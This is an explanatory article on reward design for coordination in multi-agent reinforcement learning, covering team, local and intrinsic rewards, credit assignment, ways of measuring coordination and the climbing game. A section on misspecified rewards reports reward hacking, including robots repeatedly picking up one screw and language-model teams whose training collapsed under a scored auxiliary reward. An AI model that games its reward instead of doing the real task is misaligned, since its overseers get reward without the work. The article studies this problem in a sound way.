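# Reward design for coordination in multi-agent learning: task rewards, local rewards and intrinsic rewards

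## Rewards and coordination in teams of learning agents

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent can be a robot, a video game character or a language model that can call tools. The agents learn from a numerical reward, and a designer has to decide what earns it. For a single agent, this depends mostly on the task, but for a team the designer must also decide who receives the reward and whether to reward certain ways of working together for their own sake.

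### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning proceeds in steps, and Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, gives the usual account of them. At each step the environment is in some *state*. The agent takes an *action*, the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action, and the agent receives a *reward*. The rule by which the agent chooses its actions is its *policy*. Learning adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

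return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps after the next reward counts for about 0.35. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. The *value* of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy. Some algorithms learn values and derive a policy from them, while others adjust the policy directly.

### A team in which nobody sees everything

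Picture three robots searching a damaged building for one missing person. Each has its own camera and none sees the whole building. The standard model for such a team is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, builds it from these parts:

- a set of agents, *I* (the three robots);
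- a set of states, *S*, with probabilities for the starting state (where the robots, the person and the debris are);
- a set of actions *Aᵢ* for each agent *i* (move, open a door, send a radio message), where one action from each agent makes up a joint action;
- a transition function, *T*, which gives the probability of each next state after a joint action;
- a reward function, *R*, which gives the whole team one number for a state and a joint action;
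- a set of observations *Oᵢ* for each agent, and a function *O* for how likely each combination of observations is (what the cameras show);
- a horizon, *H*, the number of steps until the end, and the discount factor γ. Usually a designer needs only one of these two.

The shared *R* makes the problem cooperative. A robot cannot see the state, so its policy has to work from its history *hᵢ*, the record of what it has done and observed so far. For three robots the joint policy is a product:

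π(a | h) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × π₂(a₂ | h₂) × π₃(a₃ | h₃)

Each robot chooses its action using only its own history. If robot 2 needs robot 1's observations, robot 1 has to send them.

This makes the space of possible policies very large. If each robot has just two actions and two possible observations, it can face 7 different histories over three steps. That allows 2⁷ = 128 deterministic policies per robot and about 2 million for a team of three. One more step brings the team's total to about 35 trillion. Learning algorithms therefore work from samples instead of searching exhaustively, and they need a reward that guides them toward good policies. The most common methods also use extra information during training, such as the true state or the other agents' policies, but afterwards each agent acts only on its own observations. Amato calls this centralized training for decentralized execution.

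The model fixes the number of agents in advance. That suits robots better than some teams of language models, in which an *orchestrator* (an agent that creates other agents, gives them subtasks and combines their results) may start more agents during a task. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, therefore lets the set of agents change over time and adds actions for starting and stopping them. This is a practical need. According to a Moonshot report that Zhang cites, the company's Kimi K2.5 orchestrator, which was trained with reinforcement learning, can run up to 100 sub-agents.

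### Who gets the reward, and for what

Suppose that in one search, Robot A clears six empty rooms. Robot B enters three of those rooms after A has left, then clears two new ones and finds the person in the second. Robot C never leaves the entrance hall. Here is what each robot earns under four rules.

| Reward | Rule in this example | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team | 1 to every robot if any robot finds the person | 1 | 1 | 1 |
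| Individual | 1 to the robot that finds the person | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Local | 0.1 for each room this robot was the first to clear | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Intrinsic | 0.1 for each room this robot had not entered before | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |

The team reward and the individual reward are both *task rewards*, since they depend only on whether an agent did the external task. They differ in which agents receive them. Experiments on groups of language models in *s³* (2026) include both. Under the team reward, an agent is rewarded whenever any teammate answers correctly, while under the individual reward only its own answer counts.

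A *local reward* is calculated separately for each agent, based on its own contribution or on what it can observe. The contribution can be only loosely related to the outcome. In one setting of *Stronger-MAS* (2025), which trains teams of language models, the local reward depends only on whether an agent's output has a valid format.

An *intrinsic reward* is given for a property of behaviour, such as novelty or influence on teammates, regardless of how the task goes. In the table, B receives 0.3 for rooms that A had already cleared, because they were new to B even though the team learned nothing. According to *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026), designers commonly apply intrinsic rewards to each agent separately, which often leads to redundant exploration. An intrinsic reward can also be a local or a team reward. The novelty reward in the table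 is local, while a reward given equally to all three robots for rooms new to the whole team would be a team reward. Jayakody, Rosati and Rajendran (2026), in *Towards Combining Task-Independent and Learned Task-Dependent Intrinsic Rewards*, also use "intrinsic" for rewards that an algorithm learns to serve the task.

*Auxiliary reward* is a name for a job. Any reward becomes auxiliary when a designer adds it to the task reward during training, and the usual form is a weighted sum:

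reward of agent *i* = task reward + β × auxiliary reward of agent *i*

The weight β can change which behaviour earns the most reward. In a building with forty rooms, a robot could earn 4 in novelty rewards by touring every room, against 1 for finding the person. If the search ends when somebody finds the person, then at β = 1 the robot earns more by continuing to tour. At β = 0.1 the whole tour is worth only 0.4, so finding the person is worth more. *Stronger-MAS* puts the weight on the team reward instead, which is equivalent up to scale. Jayakody and colleagues use a fixed weighted sum of the task reward, a learned reward and a task-independent reward. On Hanabi, a cooperative card game, this sum performed significantly better than standard baselines.

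*Reward shaping* means adding auxiliary rewards to make a task easier to learn. This can change which behaviour is best, as it did for the touring robot, but one variety, potential-based shaping, is guaranteed not to.

### Why success alone can be hard to learn from

A reward for success gives agents nothing to learn from until they succeed. If a jammed door opens only when three robots push at the same moment, and each robot picks one of ten actions at random, they will open it about once in a thousand attempts. A single robot would open an ordinary door about once in ten. Su, Sun and Yu (2026) make the general point in *The End of Reward Engineering* that *n* agents with *a* actions each have *aⁿ* joint actions, so sparse rewards become exponentially harder to find as the team grows. Yuan recommends intrinsic rewards when task rewards are sparse or missing, because they give an agent a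 reason to explore before its first success. This is harder in teams, because the number of possible joint observations also grows with the number of agents and estimates of novelty become unreliable.

*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which agent and which action deserve the credit for a success. Robot C stood in the entrance hall and received the same reward of 1 as its teammates, so training on that search makes it more likely to stand there again. C's behaviour does affect the team's chances, and over enough searches the effect will show in the average. Su and colleagues therefore seem to go too far when they write that a team reward gives "no gradient for individual improvement", meaning no direction in which to adjust one agent's policy. But C's effect is slow to appear. If the team finds the person in 60% of searches when C idles and in 70% when C helps, it takes about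 180 searches of each kind before the gap reaches twice its standard error.

Long tasks probably make this worse. Zhang argues that if training spreads one final reward evenly over every decision in a long run, the signal for any single decision becomes hard to tell from noise. The argument is informal, with no proof or rate, but it explains a trade-off for designers. Rewarding a decision as soon as it is made leaves less credit to assign afterwards than a single reward at the end, which leaves all of it.

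The figure of 180 searches also assumes that A and B behave the same way throughout, but they won't, because they are learning too. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this as a difference from single-agent learning, because each agent influences both the environment and how the others learn. Robot C might learn to take the top floor because A always starts at the bottom, only for A to switch to the top floor the following week. C's policy is now a bad one, even though neither C nor the building has changed. This problem is called *non-stationarity*. Su and colleagues suggest that a reward that produces cooperation at iteration 1,000 of training may produce defection at iteration 2,000, though they offer this as an illustration and report no experiment.

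### Internal structure and good performance

*Internal structure* means stable and useful dependence between agents, such as roles, a division of labour or shared signals. Three robots have it if each takes a different floor, or if one stays on the stairs to relay radio messages. They don't have it if they always move in convoy, because their close dependence isn't useful when they do the work of only one robot.

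How well a team coordinates is separate from how well it performs. A team can divide the floors perfectly and still fail because no robot can open the doors. In a small building, three fast robots that ignore each other may find the person every time. *Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) found that trained policies with nearly identical returns differed substantially in how the agents coordinated. Penalizing agents for choosing the same task as a teammate could change their coordination with little effect on the return.

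Structure matters even when the score is the same, partly because the score may change when the team does. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) describes pairs of agents that learned to exchange signals and earned the maximum reward. On average, the two agents interpreted the signals differently half of the time, but their errors happened to cancel out. When a third agent joined in the test phase, the group reached only 80% of the maximum.

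Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, asks when a team of language models is an integrated collective rather than just a collection of individual agents. To make such questions measurable, Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, distinguish redundancy, information about an outcome that several agents each carry, from synergy, information they carry only jointly.

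### Misspecified rewards and hacked rewards

Su and colleagues imagine warehouse robots that assemble furniture and earn points for picking up screws. After an engineer spends weeks tuning them, the robots maximize their points by repeatedly picking up and dropping the same screw.

The written reward ranks a hundred pick-ups of one screw above a finished table, but the designer does not. This mismatch is called *misspecification*, and it existed before any robot moved. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines misspecification as the written reward's failure to preserve the order of preference given by the designer's true objective. *Reward hacking* occurs when training leads the robots to exploit the mismatch, earning high reward instead of building furniture. The paper also cites a stricter formal definition, under which hacking occurs when optimizing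 the written reward lowers expected performance on the true one. A misspecified reward can therefore be harmless for a long time if the agents are too weak or too unlucky to find the mismatch.

Robot C's idleness in the entrance hall is a failure of credit assignment, not reward hacking. The team reward matches the designer's goal of finding a person, and C's idleness makes that less likely. Stating the goal more accurately would not fix the problem.

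### The dispute over task rewards

On one view, agents that learn from task rewards alone may succeed at the task but do not develop internal structure such as roles, division of labour and shared signals, so a designer who wants these has to reward them directly.

Published arguments for intrinsic rewards tend to be more cautious. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) argues that task-specific signals are hard to design and yield brittle solutions, whereas intrinsic motivation produces generic behaviour that can also protect an agent against disturbances. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, Belikov (2026) asks whether intrinsic rewards could support specialization and self-organization without a shared external objective. This is a research agenda rather than a result, and Belikov gives particular attention to cases where such rewards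 fail to produce sustained exploration or increasingly complex behaviour.

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) documents "lazy" language-model agents, which return nothing or just copy a teammate's response. These agents seem to be failing to divide the work. The obvious remedy, an auxiliary reward from a separate model that scored each turn, didn't help. Training collapsed after 30 steps, which the researchers attribute to reward hacking.

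*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) takes the opposing position. It hypothesizes that everything we call intelligence, including social skill, can be explained as a means of collecting as much reward as possible. On this view, abilities arise implicitly as an agent pursues one simple reward, provided that the environment is complex enough to demand them. The paper accepts that a designer could also write a special reward for each ability, but considers this uninteresting. Its main example is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In doing so, it acquired openings, tactics and a sense of the whole board.

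The argument for social abilities starts from the premise that other agents are part of each agent's environment. An agent that can anticipate and influence them will typically collect more reward than one that can't. So if an environment requires social intelligence, maximizing reward will produce it without a separate social objective. For example, a squirrel that wants to keep its nuts learns to mislead other animals about where they are.

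Silver and colleagues do not guarantee how much experience an agent will need, and they acknowledge that learning can fail in some constructed environments. Their social argument also concerns one agent that maximizes its own reward, and it covers behavior such as bluffing, which is not teamwork. A team that shares a single reward is a different case because it also faces the problem of assigning credit to each agent. In *Scalar Reward is Not Enough* (2023), Vamplew and colleagues raise a separate objection that intelligence includes weighing conflicting objectives, which a single number handles poorly.

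The two sides disagree partly because they are predicting different things. Silver and colleagues describe what a good maximizer would have to be able to do in a demanding environment, while the doubters are mostly worried about what training with present algorithms delivers. A building in which three robots do equally well without dividing the floors can't settle the disagreement. An informative test needs a task in which division of labour raises the task reward, agents trained on that reward alone, and a measure of division of labour that is separate from the score.

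## How to tell whether agents are coordinating

A team can outscore a single agent without coordinating at all, simply because it makes more attempts. Suppose that one robot searching alone finds the missing person 30% of the time. Three such robots that ignore each other all fail with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, so at least one of them succeeds about 66% of the time. In general, if each of *N* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, then

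chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

At *p* = 0.2, the chance of at least one success is 67% with five independent attempts and 89% with ten. A designer who compared the three robots with one robot would see the success rate double and could easily attribute the increase to teamwork.

The effect can be large in practice. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports repeated, independent attempts by one language model at SWE-bench Lite, a set of software issues to fix. A single attempt solved 15.9% of the issues. With 250 attempts per issue, at least one attempt succeeded on 56% of them. The formula with *p* = 0.159 would predict almost 100%, which is too high because *p* differs between issues: some are easy for the model, and others are nearly hopeless even with many attempts. A fair baseline therefore applies the formula to each problem separately and then averages the results.

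The formula also assumes there is a way to recognize a correct answer, such as automatic tests for code. Without such a check, majority voting and learned scoring models stopped improving after several hundred samples.

### Comparing at equal budgets

A fair baseline has the same resources as the team. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which five language-model agents answered questions and then debated them. Averaged over 14 model-benchmark pairs, a single run was right 67.0% of the time, the debate 71.5%, and a simple majority vote over the five answers given before the debate 74.7%. Comparing the debate only with a single run would suggest a gain from working together, but debating took more computation than voting on the initial answers and was less accurate.

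A team and its baseline rarely use exactly the same resources, so Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes crediting the team with a gain only if it beats a baseline that used at least as much. A gain can be ruled out if a baseline that used no more than the team performed equally well. In an audit of nine published studies, teams beat a single run in 123 comparisons, but 53 of these advantages disappeared against a baseline that used repeated samples.

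The budget should include what agents read as well as what they write. Suppose *K* agents debate for *T* rounds, each reading the others' latest messages, and let *r* be the fraction of a single attempt's text that the model writes itself. The debate then costs as much as

*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

single attempts. For five agents, two rounds and *r* = 0.5, that comes to 20 attempts, twice the number of times the agents speak.

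In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared single agents with teams on questions that require combining several facts. They gave both the same number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) for intermediate reasoning. With 500 tokens, a single agent averaged 39.0%, and debate, the best of five team designs, averaged 38.0%. Teams did better only at 100 tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning. Tran and Kiela explain the general result with a theorem from information theory, which states that messages derived from a body of evidence cannot contain more information about the answer than the evidence itself. An agent that sees all the evidence and uses it perfectly therefore cannot do better by working with other agents.

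By contrast, three robots with separate cameras could gain from communicating, because none of them sees everything, but a gain isn't guaranteed. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tested debate on a task that splits the evidence between agents, and debate scored below chance.

A matched budget shows whether a team is worth its cost, but not whether the agents depend on each other.

### Cutting, scrambling and swapping

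The direct way to test whether agents depend on a means of coordination is to disrupt it. If the robots seem to coordinate by radio, researchers can switch the radio off and see whether they do worse. But *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) warns against doing this only after training. A neural network that has always received messages may fail when it receives blanks, even if the messages never contained anything useful. The paper recommends training one team with the channel and another without it, both from scratch.

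Some researchers consider a higher reward with a communication channel than without one strong evidence that agents are communicating. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) cautions that a channel also adds capacity to the network, which might help the agents learn even if they never communicate. Scrambling the messages controls for the added capacity, because the agents keep the same network and channel throughout training but each receives random messages instead of the ones its partner sent.

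Lowe and colleagues used scrambling to distinguish *positive signaling*, where an agent's messages are related to what it observes or does, from *positive listening*, where messages change what the receiver does. Communication needs both, but most measures at the time detected only signaling.

In one experiment, two agents played short games in which each agent's payoff depended on what both did. The payoffs changed at random every round, and both agents could see them and exchange messages before acting. In the smallest games, the statistical link between an agent's message and its own next action was 0.202, against 0.001 for random messages, so the agent seemed to be announcing its intentions. But when the researchers scrambled the messages throughout training, the link was still 0.198 and the reward was practically the same.

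The signals were a by-product of the network's design. Each agent chose its message and its action using the same internal layers, so the message contained information about the action. When the agents used separate networks for the two choices, the link between message and action fell to 0.028. The receivers also had little reason to use the messages, because they could learn about as much from the payoffs.

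Lowe and colleagues measure listening by changing only the message and calculating how much the receiver's action probabilities change. This measure, the *causal influence of communication*, was at or very near its minimum in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest. The rest of the situation must stay fixed because a robot that hears "I'm going left" may sensibly go right in one building and left in another, and a measure that averages over buildings could show no relationship. Lowe and colleagues' measure covers only the receiver's next action, so it would miss an effect ten steps later. Other researchers have rewarded agents for this kind of influence, but a high value is no longer independent evidence of coordination once agents are trained to increase it.

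Swapping partners tests whether agents rely on habits that only their own team shares. Suppose Robot A always searches the ground floor because its partner searches the top. If A is paired with a robot from another team that also always searches the ground floor, nobody searches the top. A drop in the score after a swap is evidence that the original partners had adapted to each other. If the score doesn't drop, the robots may have learned to work with anyone, or they may never have depended on a partner. The test is worth running even on teams with perfect scores, because the pairs whose misunderstandings happened to cancel out did worse when a third agent joined.

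*Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) applies the definitions of signaling and listening to agents that have not trained together. It describes positive listening as a relatively weak requirement, which seems right, because an agent can meet it by reacting to every message, even if its reactions are unhelpful.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

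Some teams coordinate without a communication channel, by watching a shared result and adjusting to it. Researchers can't test these teams by cutting the channel, so they have used measures based on information theory instead.

The basic quantity is *mutual information*, written I(X; Y), which is how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Its unit is the bit, the information in the result of one fair coin toss. *Partial information decomposition* splits the information that several sources have about a target into redundancy, synergy and *unique* information, which is available from one source only. If only Robot A has seen that the cellar is empty, that information is unique to A. If A and B have both seen that the stairs are blocked, it is redundant. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates synergy with two letters,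 one containing an encrypted message and the other explaining how to decrypt it. Neither letter reveals the message alone.

With two sources the pieces add up as follows:

I(X₁; Y) = redundant + unique₁

I(X₂; Y) = redundant + unique₂

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergistic

The standard example of pure synergy is the exclusive-or of two fair coin tosses, each recorded as a 0 or a 1. The result is 1 if the tosses differ and 0 if they match.

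| First bit | Second bit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Whether the first bit is 0 or 1, the result is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the first bit alone provides no information about the result. Neither does the second. Together they determine the result, so they provide one bit of information about it. In the equations above, the first two lines equal zero, so the redundant and unique parts are zero, and the whole bit in the third line must be synergistic. If instead both sources and the target were copies of the same coin flip, the whole bit would be redundant.

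The case is harder with three coins. Suppose the result is 1 when an odd number of them show 1. Even two coins together then give no information about the result, so a test that examines agents only in pairs would find nothing.

### From bits to groups

To apply this to a team, a researcher needs a target. The *practical emergence criterion* uses the future of some signal *V* that describes the group as a whole, such as the size of its error. If *Xₖ* is what agent *k* is doing now, then

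score = I(*V* now; *V* next) − [I(*X₁* now; *V* next) + … + I(*Xₙ* now; *V* next)]

A positive score means that the group's present state predicts its next state better than the agents' separate predictions added together.

Redundancy can push the score below zero, because the first term counts shared information once and the sum counts it once for every agent. For example, three agents might all hold the same bit, and each also hold a private coin toss. The group signal has two parts, the shared bit and whether the number of heads is odd or even, and it stays the same from one step to the next. Its current value therefore predicts its next value perfectly, so the first term is 2 bits. Each agent's information alone predicts the shared bit and nothing about the other part, so the sum is 3 bits. The score is 2 − 3 = −1, even though the group has one bit of synergy. For this reason, Riedl and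 Rosas treat a negative score as inconclusive.

They describe two other criteria. *Emergence capacity* measures, for each pair of agents, how much synergistic information their present behaviour has about their joint future. It needs no group signal, but it misses anything that exists only among three or more agents. The third and most rigorous criterion is whether the group signal predicts the agents' future in a way that their individual present states cannot. It requires the full statistics of every agent's behaviour, which are rarely available.

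### Ten agents and a hidden number

Riedl tried these ideas in October 2025 on a guessing game for language models. Ten agents, all running on GPT-4.1, each choose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers must sum to a hidden target. The agents cannot talk, see each other's guesses or find out the group's size. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

Agents do badly in this game when they all reason the same way. Suppose ten agents' guesses must add up to 74. If they all guess 7, the total is 70, which is too low, so they all move up to 8 and the total becomes 80, which is too high. They can go back and forth like this forever. They could succeed if six guessed 7 and four guessed 8, but nobody can tell each agent which number to guess.

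Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three prompts. The *plain* prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The *persona* prompt also gave each agent a name, a job and a personality. The third prompt added an instruction to think about what the other agents might guess and to complement them.

Groups can look organized by chance, so Riedl compared the real data with versions shuffled in two ways. The first swaps guesses between agents within a round, which keeps the total the same but removes any stable roles. The second rearranges guesses in time, which disrupts how agents adjust to each other from round to round. Riedl also simulated agents that follow the midpoint rule mechanically and therefore cannot coordinate.

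| | Plain | Persona | Persona + thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical criterion, typical group above shuffled data | yes | yes | yes (p = 0.02) |
| Groups that individually pass the emergence capacity test | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Emergence capacity above the simulated agents, in a stricter analysis | no | no | yes |
| Trios of agents predict the group's next error | no | no | yes |

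Agents with personas developed more stable habits, such as always guessing lower than the rest, and the third prompt made these habits even more stable. Success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts, so the score alone would not have revealed these differences. Groups of three agents predicted the whole group's next error little better than the best pair within them, so the coordination seems to have been mostly between pairs.

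The interaction between synergy and redundancy predicted whether a group would succeed (β = 0.24, p = 0.014), though neither did alone. Synergy helped more in groups with more redundancy, and vice versa. Riedl interprets this to mean that team members need enough in common to pursue the same goal and enough difference to contribute separate things to it, which is plausible, but the evidence is fairly thin. Riedl randomized the prompts, not the amount of synergy, and a separate analysis of whether the third prompt improved success by increasing synergy fell just short of significance (p = 0.053). Successful groups also stop playing early and so generate less data. Riedl handled this by measuring only the first ten rounds and reweighting for the 23% of groups that had already finished.

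The measures are more informative about a condition than about any single group. Only about 3.5% of groups individually passed the practical criterion at the 5% level, no more than expected by chance. The evidence comes from pooling hundreds of groups, which a designer with one trained team can't do.

Stable differences between agents are not necessarily useful either. Riedl repeated the experiment with other models, including the small Llama 3.1 8B. Between 80% and 92% of the Llama groups had agents with measurably different habits, but only 5.5% to 14% of them found the number.

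The study prompted its agents and did not train or reward them, so their policies did not change through learning. It tests a way to measure coordination and offers no evidence about which rewards produce it.

### Where the measures break down

The three equations for two sources contain four unknowns, so solving them requires a separate measure of redundant information. Liardi and colleagues compare 19 such measures and find no consensus. No measure can have every property that researchers want from a decomposition, because some of those properties contradict each other.

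The measures disagree even in very simple cases. For example, if the target is the pair of results from two independent coin tosses, each toss provides one bit of information about it and both together provide two. Some measures give each toss one unique bit, with no redundancy or synergy. The original measure from 2010 instead gives one bit of redundancy, because both tosses provide the same *amount* of information. By the equations, there must then also be one bit of synergy.

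This matters for emergence capacity because its target is also a pair, the joint future of two agents. As in the coin example, a measure of the second kind would show synergy between two agents that never react to each other and each just repeat their own last guess. Both redundancy measures that Riedl used are of this kind. The comparison with simulated agents is therefore the more informative control, since those agents follow their own routines without coordinating. Only the third prompt passed this control, but when the same strict analysis used a different one, which removed simple trends over time, the plain and persona groups passed and the third prompt failed. The practical criterion avoids the dispute about redundancy because it uses only ordinary mutual information.

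Small samples also make unrelated things look related. Suppose two agents each choose high or low by tossing a coin, and a researcher records ten transitions from one round to the next. The pair's current choices carry no information about its next choices, but the usual estimate, which treats observed frequencies as the real probabilities, will average about 0.7 bits. Riedl reduces this bias by sorting guesses into two categories, smoothing the frequencies and subtracting the estimate obtained from shuffled data. However, using only two categories can also hide real structure.

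Finally, the number of pieces in the decomposition grows very quickly as sources are added. Two sources give 4 pieces, three give 18, four give 166 and five give 7,579. Six give more than 7.8 million, and Riedl and Rosas consider the full calculation intractable from that point. Researchers can instead calculate selected pieces, examine small subsets of agents, or use a summary such as O-information, which gives the balance between synergy and redundancy without separating them. Each of these options loses information. For example, O-information could be zero both for a team with equal amounts of synergy and redundancy and for a team with neither.

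### The case for using it anyway

Riedl and Rosas know these problems well, but in October 2026 they still argued that claims of emergence in AI should rest on information decomposition. They object that researchers use "synergy" to mean different things, such as a team beating its best member, parts of a neural network interacting, or a person working better with an AI system. Without a shared definition, they argue, nobody can compare these claims or show that one is false. They propose that a system's behaviour counts as emergent only if the system has synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task.

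Riedl and Rosas largely accept the objection that simpler measures would do, and they don't want to replace them. But they argue that a simple measure of dependence gives a high value both to ten agents doing the same thing and to ten agents doing complementary things, and a designer needs to know which of the two is happening. They see the decomposition partly as a way to state what a simpler test has and hasn't established, even when nobody can calculate the decomposition in full.

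They also ask researchers to report what they count as a part, what the target is and how far ahead it lies. Researchers should try a second redundancy measure that could give a different result from the first, and check the whole procedure on cases with known answers, such as the exclusive-or. To claim that something causes synergy, they should vary it at random, because a correlation is not enough.

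This is a good standard, and it applies to one of Riedl and Rosas's own suggestions. In a list of design choices, they propose that individual rewards make agents more independent, that shared rewards increase synergy, and that rewards shaped for coordination increase it further. They cite no experiment to support this.

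## When a shared task reward is enough

A team can get stuck with a mediocre outcome even when its shared reward ranks every outcome correctly. Claus and Boutilier (1998) showed this in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, using a two-agent game with only nine outcomes.

### The climbing game

Robots A and B each choose action 1, 2 or 3 at the same moment, and both receive the reward in the table.

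| | B: action 1 | B: action 2 | B: action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: action 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| A: action 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| A: action 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is 11, which they get if both choose action 1. Suppose that they are *independent learners*, meaning that each one keeps track of what its own actions earn and ignores the other robot. At first both choose at random, so A meets each of B's actions a third of the time. A's average rewards are then

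- action 1: (11 − 30 + 0) / 3 ≈ −6.3
- action 2: (−30 + 7 + 6) / 3 ≈ −5.7
- action 3: (0 + 0 + 5) / 3 ≈ 1.7

B's averages are about −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. Action 3 looks best to both robots, so they settle on it and earn 5. If A then experiments, it finds that action 2 earns 6 against B's action 3. Once A switches to action 2, B also does better with action 2, and the reward rises to 7.

The robots' reward stops rising there. A robot that tries action 1 alone gets −30, so they can reach 11 only if both try it in the same round. If each robot still experiments in 10% of rounds, split evenly between its two other actions, both try action 1 about once in 400 rounds. With this much experimentation, a robot gets about −26 on average from action 1 and about 5 from action 2.

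Claus and Boutilier's simulated agents followed this route from 5 to 6 to 7 and stayed there. The agents also experimented less over time, which made them less and less likely to leave. Claus and Boutilier proved that such learners almost surely reach an *equilibrium*, where neither agent can gain by changing its action alone, but both 7 and 11 are equilibria. The proof also covers agents that can see each other's actions, so observing a partner doesn't guarantee 11 either.

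Researchers call this effect *relative overgeneralization*. *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Wei and Luke, 2016) defines it as agents preferring a worse equilibrium to a better one because their actions in the worse one do better when paired with arbitrary actions by a partner. Action 3 never does very badly, whatever the partner does, while action 1 can do very well or very badly depending on the partner's action. If B divides its other choices evenly between actions 2 and 3, A should prefer action 1 only when B chooses action 1 more than about 61% of the time. B is in much the same position, and neither agent has a reason to switch to action 1 first.

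The problem also occurs outside toy games and old algorithms. Shi and Liu (2022), in *CURO*, found it in deep learning methods, both those that learn values and those that adjust the policy directly. Extra information during training may not help. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works through the climbing game with a centralized critic, a network that estimates values during training from all the agents' actions. The individual agents still could not use this information to cooperate.

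Most fixes keep the task reward and change how agents learn from it. An agent could be optimistic and judge each action by the best reward that action has earned, in which case it would prefer action 1, whose best reward is 11. This backfires when rewards are noisy, because a lucky reward can make a bad action look good. Wei and Luke's *lenient* learners therefore judge actions by their best rewards early on, while their partners are still acting more or less at random, and gradually shift to average rewards. Shi and Liu change the reward temporarily, so that agents practise on versions of the task with adjusted rewards before they face the real one. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes most optimistic methods as heuristics that work in practice but have little theory behind them.

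The climbing game is a warning to designers, but it is weak evidence for the claim that task rewards produce no internal structure. When the robots settle on the payoff of 7, each robot's action is good only because of what the other does, so they are coordinating, but on a worse outcome than they could reach. Rewarding coordination itself might not help, since two robots that reliably match on action 2 are as well coordinated as two that match on action 1. The trap also depends on the size of the penalty for a mismatch. When Claus and Boutilier varied this penalty in a similar game, agents found an optimal outcome more often as the penalty approached zero.

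### Sorting private numbers

The best evidence that a team reward can produce internal structure comes from *s³*. Its teams consist of four copies of a small language model, with no leader and no assigned roles. Each agent works on its own copy of the task. At any time it can message one teammate or all of them, or read what they have sent. All four receive the same reward:

team reward = *S* × (1 − 0.25 × fraction of the team's token allowance used)

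*S* is 1 if at least one agent gives the correct answer and 0 otherwise. A team that succeeds using half its token allowance gets a reward of 0.875, one that succeeds using all of it gets 0.75, and one that fails gets 0 however little it wrote. The token penalty applies only to successful teams because otherwise a failing team could raise its reward by giving up early. The penalty goes slightly beyond the task itself, but it treats messages and private reasoning alike, so it doesn't reward any particular way of working together.

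Nobody estimates how much each agent contributed. Instead, eight teams attempt the same problem independently, and the training algorithm compares them:

advantage of a team = (its reward − average reward of the eight teams) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

If two teams earn 0.9 and the other six fail, the successful teams get an advantage of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. Training makes everything the successful teams' agents wrote more likely and everything the failed teams' agents wrote less likely. An agent that idled in a successful team gets undeserved credit, as Robot C did, but this averages out over many comparisons. If all eight teams earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the agents learn nothing from that problem.

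In the *information aggregation* task, each of four agents receives a private number from 1 to 99, and the team succeeds if any agent submits all four numbers in ascending order. The hard part is getting all the numbers to one agent, since sorting them is easy. On problems held back for testing, teams succeeded 1.6% of the time before training and 93% after 200 rounds of training.

Two alternatives given the same number of attempts did much worse. Imitation, which trained the model to reproduce what successful teams had written, reached 35%, and individual reward reached 13%.

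Records of who sent what to whom can be used to measure coordination separately from the score. Early in training, about half the teams had an agent that never sent its number. Later, agents began to broadcast their numbers to everyone, at first repeatedly. By the end, each agent broadcast exactly once in about 80% of teams. Agents also stopped waiting for others to go first, and the share that read their messages before sending their own number fell from 20% to 0.4%. It is fairly clear that this pattern spread because it worked better. Early in training, teams in which everyone broadcast once succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than teams that conversed in direct messages, on the same problems and with the same policy.

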